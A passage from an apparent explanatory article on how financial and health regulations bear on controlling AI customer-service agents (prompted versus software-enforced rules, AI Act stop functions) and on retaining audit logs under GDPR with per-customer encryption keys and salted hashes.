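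Rule 3110 and the FCA's guidance go further, but they let the firm choose the method. A firm could argue that a well-tested prompt, daily comparisons with the ledger and a quick way to correct mistakes amount to a reasonable system. A regulator might well accept that argument for small refunds. It would be harder to defend for a rule whose violations the firm can't reverse, especially if an inexpensive check would have prevented them. The FCA's reference to real-time controls also supports using such a check, because a monthly review can't stop a payment that is about to go out. But a prompt also works in real time, and the guidance doesn't rule it out.

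HIPAA comes closest to requiring enforcement. Alongside audit controls, its security rule includes an access standard that requires technical measures to admit only people and software programs with access rights. A sentence in a prompt is hardly such a measure. But if a clinic gives its agent a service account with rights to every patient's record, the agent has access rights, and this standard alone doesn't settle whether software must limit the agent to one patient at a time.

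Article 14 of the AI Act has a narrower requirement, that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This function has to sit outside the model so that it works even if the model fails to follow an instruction to stop. It halts the whole system and doesn't check individual actions against a policy.

Regulators can require enforced constraints. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange to reject any order that would exceed a customer's total preset credit or capital limits. This control is similar to the bank's refund check. The rule dates from 2010 and isn't about language models, but a broker would still need the control if an AI agent placed the orders.

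For most customer service agents, then, the law requires a firm to show that it is in control but lets it choose how. This gives the firm a practical reason to enforce its most important rules in software, because an enforced check can record each decision as it runs. For a prompted rule, the firm has to build its case from test results, transcripts and reviewed samples.

### Long retention and data minimisation

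Storage is cheap enough that the bank could keep every decision record. If its agent makes ten tool calls in each of a million conversations a year, and each call produces a one-kilobyte record, the log would grow by about 10 gigabytes a year, or 60 gigabytes over six years.

The difficulty with keeping transcripts is privacy. In a chat about an overdraft fee, a customer may mention that she has lost her job or is leaving her husband. The longer the bank keeps the transcript, the more people may read it or steal it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The UK has a similar law. A firm therefore can't justify keeping every transcript indefinitely just by calling it an audit log.

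The GDPR lets a firm refuse a customer's request to delete data that another law requires it to keep, which reduces the conflict between the duty to keep records and the duty to delete personal data. It is harder to decide what to do with records that no law requires but that might be useful later, such as the full trace of a conversation that went well.

Storing the three kinds of record separately helps, because they don't all have to be kept for the same length of time. The decision record of the $140 refund contains a customer number, an amount and a monthly total. It doesn't need her name, her reasons for asking or the rest of the chat. The bank could keep these short records for as long as customers can complain or sue. It could delete traces after a few months, once engineers no longer need them, and keep transcripts for as long as the law requires. A brokerage firm has less freedom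 with transcripts because Rule 17a-4 sets a three-year minimum.

If a bank replaces a customer's name with a number in its log, someone who steals only the log learns much less. The record still isn't anonymous, because the bank can look the number up.

If the bank deleted the $0 from the "facts read" field to protect personal data, nobody could replay the decision. When a model does the check on investment advice, the facts are the conversation itself, so the bank has to keep the relevant part of the text if it wants to review the verdict later.

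Deleting a record from a hash chain also breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt the personal details in each record before calculating the hash. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain remains valid, but nobody can read the details.

A separate key for each customer and month lets the bank delete the customer's December records without losing her January ones. One key per customer would force it to delete all her records at once, and with a single key for the whole log, it couldn't delete anything until it could delete everything. If she complains in March, the bank can also keep her December key until it has settled the complaint, while other customers' keys expire on schedule.

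A simpler design deletes the details and keeps only their hash, but someone may still be able to recover the details from it. If the hash covers only an eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers in a minute or two and find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing it prevents this, provided the bank deletes that value along with the details.
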